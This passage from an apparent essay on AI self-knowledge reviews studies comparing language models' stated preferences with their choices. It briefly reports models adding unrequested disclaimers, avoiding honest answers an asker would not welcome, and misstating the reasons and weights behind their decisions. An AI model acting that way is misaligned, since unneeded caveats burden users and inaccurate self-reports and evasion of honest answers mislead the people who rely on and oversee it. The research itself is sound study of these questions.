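On the detective view, a model's report can detect a weight without the model representing itself, as long as the report depends on that weight in the right way. A thermometer likewise detects temperature without representing itself as a thermometer. Singh and colleagues' objection therefore matters more to whether a model knows its own mind than to whether its reports can be wrong.

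### Whether a weight is a want

The weights summarise how a model chooses, but a detective theorist can deny that they are wants, because the models were instructed to imagine being Macbeth. An actor can know which flat Macbeth would take without wanting a flat. Betley and colleagues' experiment is closer to the question in this respect, because the tendency to take risks belonged to the model and not to a character it was playing.

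Taken as a theory of what preferences are, revealed preference implies that a model's stable pattern of choice is its preference, whoever it is choosing for. On that view, the experiments show that a model's report can misstate its preference, but they don't show that the ranking behind its choices can. On a dispositional theory like Schwitzgebel's, picking one of two described flats is at most a small part of wanting that flat.

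The researchers' standard also depends on the assumption that a model tends to choose what it scores highly, which they use to estimate its weights. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows the opposite reading, that a model has the reverse weights and tends to choose what it scores lowest. The small Qwen3 models would then be partly right about their weights and bad at choosing. There is little reason to believe this, since the researchers trained the models to pick the higher-scoring option, but the choices alone can't rule it out.

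The experiments also don't show that a model's ranking is wrong by its own standard. GPT-4o's learned weights didn't perfectly match the intended ones because the researchers didn't fully succeed in teaching it the preferences they had in mind. Like the system that made quartz, it may have had exactly the preferences it acted on.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

Most studies compare what models say they prefer with what they choose, without first training a preference into them. Questionnaire answers often match behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about habits typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09 on average, though the correlation was higher for wordiness,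 at 0.40.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a correlation of 0.32 between ten models' answers to a values questionnaire and their decisions in realistic dilemmas. The correlation for people was only 0.41, so a weak match isn't unique to models. Questionnaires ask about values in general, and someone who values honesty can still have good reasons to keep quiet in a particular case.

Other methods give better results. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found reliable correlations between models' stated preferences and what they did when they explored a virtual environment or picked topics of conversation. Tagliabue and Dung were mainly interested in welfare, and they remain uncertain whether this measures it.

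The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models give neutral answers about their general preferences greatly improved the match with their forced choices, because it removed comparisons in which they had little or no preference. But when models could stay neutral in the choices themselves, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

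Some of the "choices" in this research are hypothetical. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compared the principles models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model saying what it would do about a runaway trolley doesn't actually face that decision. They instead offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model start work on the task it picked.

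The models were more likely to choose a shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions when the asker wouldn't welcome an honest answer. More capable models were less likely to rank options in a circle the way the engineer did, so older evidence of incoherent preferences may not apply to newer systems.

Several models strongly favoured an option because of where it appeared in the question. Wang and colleagues subtracted this effect before calculating preferences. This correction is sensible, but it assumes that a model can't prefer whichever option comes first.

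To check a report about a particular choice, we need to know what drove that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four models, including GPT-5-mini, choices between options with four attributes. In one set, the options were drugs that differed in attributes such as safety and efficacy. The models picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used earlier choices to estimate each attribute's weight, then multiplied that weight by the difference between the options on that attribute.

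Suppose safety has a weight of 2 and efficacy 1.5. If the chosen drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, safety contributes 2 and efficacy contributes 3. If the model reports safety as its main reason, it correctly identifies the attribute it generally weights most heavily, but efficacy contributed more to this choice.

The estimated weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the models named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61% of the time. Some of these matches required no self-knowledge, because anyone can name the deciding attribute when a drug is better on only one. Mismatches were more common when two attributes contributed almost equally.

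Freedman and Toni tested 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as the reason for its choice differed from the one inferred from its behaviour. Removing the inferred attribute from the question changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named attribute. The inferred attribute was therefore the better indicator of what influenced the choice, though the named one often mattered too.

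Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked how models weigh missing an illness against diagnosing one that isn't there. If missing it is 10 times as bad and those are the only two errors to consider, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability *p* satisfies

*10p > 1 − p*

which means above about 9%. A model that reports a ratio of 10 but diagnoses only above 25% is acting as if the ratio were 3.

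The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and let them defer a diagnosis. The models generally overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness. The preferences they reported predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while preferences inferred from their choices predicted 61% to 82%. The inferred preferences had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama, the difference almost disappeared when it reported its preferences for a specific case. Newer systems have replaced all these models and may report their preferences more accurately.

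Giving a model an explicit probability of illness, even its own earlier estimate, changed the preferences implied by its choices. It deferred less often, as if deferring had become less desirable. A report of its preferences could therefore be right for one way of asking and wrong for another, and it isn't clear which the report should have matched.
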